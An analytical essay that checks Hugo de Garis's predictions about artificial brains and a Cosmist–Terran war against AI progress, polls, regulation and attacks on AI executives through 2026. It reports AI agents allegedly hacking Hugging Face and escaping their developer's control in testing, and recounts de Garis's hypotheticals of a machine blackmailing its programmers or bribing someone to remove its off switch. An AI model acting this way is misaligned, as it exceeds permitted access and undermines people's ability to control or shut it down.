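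De Garis expected the artificial brain industry to be established by 2010 and thriving by 2020. In 2010 neural networks were still mainly a research subject, so he missed the first date. By 2020 large companies relied on them for translation and speech recognition. If those networks count as artificial brains, his forecast for 2020 was partly met.

He also reported that "some people" expected scanners to show individual synapses, the connections between neurons, by about 2020, which would let engineers copy a whole brain into a computer. He adopted that date, though he allowed that a good enough scan might take 50 years or more. The forecast failed for living human brains. A typical hospital scanner shows details about a millimetre across, and in 2025 researchers counted roughly 500 million synapses in one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. To do so, they had to slice dead tissue and photograph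 it with electron microscopes. Another group had already mapped a fruit fly's whole brain this way, but a human brain is about a million times larger than the piece of mouse brain.

### Human-level AI

De Garis was much more cautious about intelligence than about hardware. In 2001 he wrote of artificial brains, "I doubt they will reach human intelligence levels within 50 years, but who knows". In another passage he thought it would take at least 50 years "to even begin to make real achievements" in building them.

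On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

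The claim about "real achievements" is therefore wrong, unless a brain has to be built the way de Garis built his. He also doubted that machines would reach human level by 2051. That date is still ahead, but whether the forecast has already failed depends on what "human level" means. AI can now solve mathematical problems that human experts couldn't solve for more than 150 years, but it can't yet run a household. If the term covers everything a person can do, including physical work, he could still be right, though 2051 now looks very late for that.

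De Garis expected slow progress because he thought engineers would have to wait while neuroscientists worked out the brain's thousands of pieces one at a time. He expected decades to pass between the first signs of machine intelligence and explosive growth, an interval he called the "climbing time". Only four years separate ChatGPT from the Riemann proof. Explosive growth in his sense may still be some way off, but progress so far has been much faster than he expected. He conceded that a climbing time of only a few years would be too short for his political camps to form.

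In 2001, de Garis expected hardware advances too early and machine intelligence too late, but not all his forecasts fit this pattern. He also expected household robots and a trillion-dollar industry too early. The range of 2009 to 2039 in his 1989 essay looks much better today than the later dates he adopted.

### A different route

Both errors come from the route he expected. De Garis thought that atomic hardware would give engineers the capacity, that molecular tools would reveal how the brain works, and that evolution would then produce the circuits. AI companies needed none of this. They trained fairly simple networks, only loosely modelled on the brain, by gradient descent on conventional silicon chips.

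Gradient descent calculates whether strengthening or weakening each connection in a network would reduce the network's errors, then adjusts all the connections slightly and accordingly. De Garis's genetic algorithm got only one score for the whole network and had to flip bits at random to find an improvement. That was workable with the 2,048 bits of his doctoral networks, but it is far too slow with billions of connections.

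Gradient descent, the better method, was already available when de Garis started. His 1989 essay cites *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the book that made it popular for training neural networks. His later hardware, the CAM-Brain Machine, could not use it because gradient descent needs signals that vary by small amounts, and the machine's signals were single bits.

De Garis was right more generally, though, that people would not design intelligent machines part by part. He argued that an automatic process would find the circuits by scoring how well they performed, as gradient descent does.

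He was also largely right that the builders would not understand what they built. In 1989 he wrote of artilects' "unfathomable complexity". He later attributed this to his evolutionary method, but gradient descent also produces systems that their builders don't understand. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps inside one of their language models. It showed, for instance, that the model picked a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing.

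Those results are better than de Garis expected. He thought people would have to "abandon all hope" of fully understanding an artilect, and that taking apart a single module would be tedious and teach engineers little. Most current models also keep the same connections after training, so developers can test the network they will release. De Garis was thinking of machines that keep rewriting themselves while in use, and a test of one could be out of date as soon as it was finished.

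## The predicted Cosmist–Terran conflict and the AI politics of the 2020s

De Garis expected the public to grow afraid of unpredictable machines and then turn on the people building them. In the scenario in his 2001 draft, intellectuals start a debate, and the public becomes uneasy as the machines improve. Governments set up advisory boards, and extremists attack AI companies. After a serious incident, the United Nations attempts a ban, which some states resist. The most committed Cosmists go underground or into space, and war follows in the second half of the century.

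De Garis dated only the first stage and the war. He expected the other stages to come between them, so one that hasn't happened yet isn't a failed prediction.

### Debate, unease and advisory boards

De Garis expected intellectuals to be debating the artilect vigorously well before 2010, a forecast that by his own account was only partly met. Some were debating it by then, including Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who argued in *Wired* in April 2000 that researchers should give up the most dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots. But de Garis complained in his 2008 paper that philosophers were "largely unaware of the issue" and that the debate was still mostly confined to technologists.

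De Garis expected public unease to begin at home, as people replaced their household robots with cleverer ones and started to ask where it would end. This stage has been reached, at least in the United States, though chatbots prompted the unease more than robots did. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In another September poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

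De Garis also predicted that AI researchers would raise the alarm before anyone else, because they would see the danger first. This prediction has held too. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. But de Garis was wrong to expect that the heads of the industry would all fight any limit on their products. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists one.

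The advisory boards exist as well. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, other countries followed, and about 30 governments nominated experts to advise on an international safety report published in January 2025. The White House went further in September 2026 with an accord on what it calls "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary, whereas a Terran would want a legal limit on machine intelligence.

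### Attacks and incidents

For the next stage, de Garis predicted that Terran "hate groups" would sabotage AI companies, that leading researchers would need bodyguards, and that extremists would assassinate company heads.

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he has pleaded not guilty. Police found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a woman who had phoned the man's hotel to ask for a late checkout. New details about his mental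 health came out at a hearing in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that he needed to warn someone and that an executive was "going to be killed." The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Ellis and colleagues found that police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that executives were reconsidering their security.

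Some of the threats had little to do with opposing AI. One man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees had applied for a job there and accused the company of theft. South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. According to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), he was apparently joking after the chatbot's answers frustrated him.

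This stage of the forecast has partly come true. There has been one serious attack and a series of threats, decades before de Garis expected war, but no organised Terran group has claimed responsibility for any of them, and no AI executive has been killed.

De Garis was less sure what the serious incident would be. His candidates included a household machine that poisons its owners, soldier robots that run out of control, a stock market shock and a network of artilects that blackmails its programmers for better hardware. He doubted the incident would happen first in people's homes, because companies would test household products too carefully.

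The nearest match so far is an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a suit that seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI says the suit is without merit. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026).

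This stage of de Garis's forecast has been partly met. He was right that machines would escape their builders' control well before they became artilects. But he predicted an incident bad enough to make most of society demand a halt, whereas the attack on Hugging Face has led to lawsuits.

### A ban, and the states that resist it

The United Nations has not tried to ban AI development. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it, but neither can restrict development. The predicted ban is not yet due, though people have begun to ask for one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative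 Greg Casar have proposed a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence. A poll found that 68% of voters backed the bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

De Garis used Japan as an example of why countries would struggle to agree on a ban. If Japan stopped and Korea or China did not, he argued, Japan would lose its lead and its standard of living would fall. The argument has turned out to be a good one, although Trump is now making it about the United States. He opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. De Garis also forecast a growing rivalry between the United States and China over the following half century, and he has been right so far.

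De Garis didn't foresee that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, would publish a warning like the Terrans'. In November 2026 it ran an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. One essay doesn't commit China to a treaty, but it weakens the assumption that one side would never discuss limits.

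In the remaining stages of the 2001 draft, a secret Cosmist society sends a few hundred people, disguised as miners or perhaps a religious order, to an asteroid. Recruiters test their loyalty, possibly with truth drugs. The colonists build artilects in hidden rooms and deter Earth with a weapon such as a plague of molecular robots. In the 2008 paper, the Terrans instead seize a world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. Neither the flight nor the war is due yet.

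There is also little sign of AI builders going into hiding. They run some of the world's most valuable companies and train their largest models in data centres too big to conceal. De Garis worried that enforcing a ban would require a police state, because nanotechnology would let people build artilects in their basements. At present, though, inspectors could find the largest projects by their buildings and electricity use.

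### Who counts as a Cosmist or a Terran

Taken literally, de Garis's definition of a Cosmist could include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet they kept building AI. But they say they are building it to benefit people and trying to reduce the risk, whereas de Garis's Cosmists want to build artilects for their own sake, and the most fanatical would sacrifice a billion human lives for a single artilect.

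A few people hold views close to that. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. The writer Daniel Faggella wants humanity to aim for a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and so valuable in itself that people would gladly let it decide the future. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. Other accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, want fast progress because they expect it to cure diseases and make people richer, so they are not Cosmists in de Garis's sense. Neither Sutton nor Faggella calls for a war to bring about the succession they describe.

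Few of AI's opponents would go as far as de Garis's Terrans, who would kill to stop anyone from building artilects. Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll. The Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition could be lifted if certain conditions were met. Many people worry mainly about work. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press, in the report that Fortune carried, that his main concern was losing jobs, and he later brought up the film *Terminator*. He might vote for a Terran party, but regulation that protected his job would probably give him much of what he wants.

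The split only loosely follows party lines. Majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so. Similar shares of each party want the government to keep AI under human control. They differ more over competition with China, which matters more to Republicans, and environmental harm, which worries Democrats more. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. De Garis predicted Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties, but so far no large party has organised around the issue.

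The war de Garis forecast would need two sides that can each raise an army. People who disagree about AI today live in the same countries and often vote for the same party. The United States and China have armies, but both are competing to build AI, and a war between them would be fought over power, including control of AI.

### The audience votes

De Garis had some evidence that people would divide evenly. After his lectures, he asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to vote yes, but usually 40% to 60% did. This made him gloomier, because he thought an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

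De Garis doesn't report how many audiences voted, how large they were or where he asked them. People who choose to attend a lecture on godlike machines are likely to be more interested in them than the average voter. They had also just listened to a speaker who finds artilects magnificent, and voting yes had no consequences for them. The votes show that yes is not a rare answer among interested people, but they can't show how a whole population would divide.

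The closest poll question produced a less even result. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The rest were not all in favour, since polls of this kind usually include many unsure respondents. De Garis's audiences had to choose yes or no, although he noticed that most of them were, like him, "highly ambivalent", and ambivalent people seem unlikely to kill over the question.

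De Garis's predictions about the size of the two camps conflict. In his war chapter he expects most people to become Terrans, because fear is a powerful emotion. Later he says the two camps will become aware of the problem "in roughly equal numbers", and a few pages after that he describes the Cosmists fleeing a "vast Terran majority". He needs the camps to be equal to explain why the Terrans could not win quickly and easily. If the Terrans are a vast majority and control every government, as he also predicts, a short campaign of arrests looks more likely than a world war.

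### From a dispute to billions of deaths

De Garis gives two reasons why the dispute would end in a huge war. He has a "gut feeling" that a conflict will be major if both sides hate each other and have equally advanced weapons. He also thinks, based on his graph, that billions of deaths will be normal for a major war by then.

His favourite comparison weakens the first reason. He often says that the artilect will divide this century as the ownership of capital divided the last one. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed passionately about capital and had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. Millions died in the wars they fought through allies, but the two countries never went to war with each other directly.

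The graph's forecast depends heavily on which wars de Garis included and how many deaths he assigned them. If we use the middle of his range for the Second World War, deaths doubled about every 21 years after the Napoleonic Wars, and at that rate a war in 2090 would kill around nine billion people, more than are alive now. But historians usually put the Napoleonic Wars at several million deaths, not his one million. Starting from five million lowers the 2090 figure to about 1.5 billion. He also left out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 25 million people by 1864. Extending a line from that war through the Second World War gives only about half a billion deaths in 2090.

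Statisticians who study war have found no typical death toll for each period. In the 1940s the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that most wars are small and a very few are enormous, with no usual size in between. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, confirmed this pattern in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and found no clear trend towards larger or smaller wars. In his model the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is about 1,300 years, which implies a chance of roughly 2.5% in any half-century.

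That estimate counts only deaths in battle and assumes that future wars will resemble past ones, so the real chance of a billion deaths of all kinds could be higher. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Their estimate is enough to show, without de Garis's graph, that a major war could kill billions, but he offers little beyond his gut feeling as a reason to expect this dispute to cause one.

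### The objections he answered

Readers of his website sent de Garis objections, and he printed many of them in the 2001 draft with his replies.

Several people thought humans and machines would merge. De Garis replied that people would convert at different speeds and that the human part would soon stop mattering. Someone who grew to the size of his asteroid computer would be almost entirely machine. He imagined a mother who adds a grain of artilect material to her baby's brain and finds that only a trillionth of its thinking is still human. But he conceded that the human part would matter while the implants were small, and he found it hard to judge whether everyone might convert. If conversion were slow and popular, the Terrans might dwindle before there were any artilects to fight over.

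Others expected peaceful coexistence. One reader pointed out that humans evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them. De Garis answered that humans butcher cows and pigs without much thought, and that no responsible Terran leader would risk the species on an artilect's goodwill. A third group asked why people couldn't switch the machines off. He replied that stopping an artilect spread across a network would mean destroying a network everyone depended on, and that a single machine might bribe someone, perhaps with a cure for cancer, to remove the switch.

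These replies give good reasons to fear artilects, but they don't show that frightened people would start a war. That prediction depends on de Garis's assumption that Terrans will accept no risk at all. Governments have lived with the risk of nuclear war since the 1940s, and starting a gigadeath war to avoid extinction would itself be a terrible risk.

He also listed eight ways the catastrophe might be avoided and rejected them one at a time. Yet he thought one of them, in which people adapt to the artilects and the artilects then leave the planet, was "definitely" plausible. He felt that another, in which the Cosmists escape and their artilects leave the solar system, "might just be the one that happens in reality". The eight outcomes are largely alternatives to one another, so their probabilities can be added. If each had only an 8% chance, the chance of avoiding the war he called almost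 certain would be 64%.

### The climbing time

The objection that made de Garis think hardest was that machines might improve too quickly for people to form opposing camps. He answered that this depended on the time between the first signs of machine intelligence and its explosive growth. If it were less than about five years, he wrote, there would be no real debate and no war between Cosmists and Terrans, though there might still be a war between people and artilects, which people would have no chance of winning. With ten years, he thought, the debate could start and grow into a war.

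He expected the climb to begin no earlier than 2030 and to last at least ten years, probably much longer. He was confident enough of this to reject the idea of humans fighting machines. He told Bayley, his interviewer at Vice, that people would become alarmed before the machines got really smart.

The answer for 2026 depends on when the climb began, which is hard to date because "first signs of intelligence" is vague. If it began with ChatGPT in November 2022, the five years end in November 2027. Some forecasters expected explosive growth by about then, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Douthat (2025) questioned about his forecast for 2027 in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. If growth did take off that soon, de Garis's condition would rule out the war he predicted. If the climb began with the neural networks of the 2010s, it has already lasted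 more than ten years.

De Garis was wrong about how long a debate would take to develop. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, Americans had a bill to ban superintelligence, polls on human extinction and a firebombing case. Opposing armies would take much longer to form, and a Cosmist colony in space would take even longer.

De Garis has seen modern AI and still predicts the war. In a recent interview, summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, he is impressed by current systems, doubts that people can keep control of machines that improve themselves, and remains torn between the Cosmists and the Terrans. But for the two camps to still be arguing in 2050, the rise in AI capabilities that began in 2022 would have to last at least 28 years. That would require either progress to slow a great deal or governments to agree on a ban and maintain it for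 decades.
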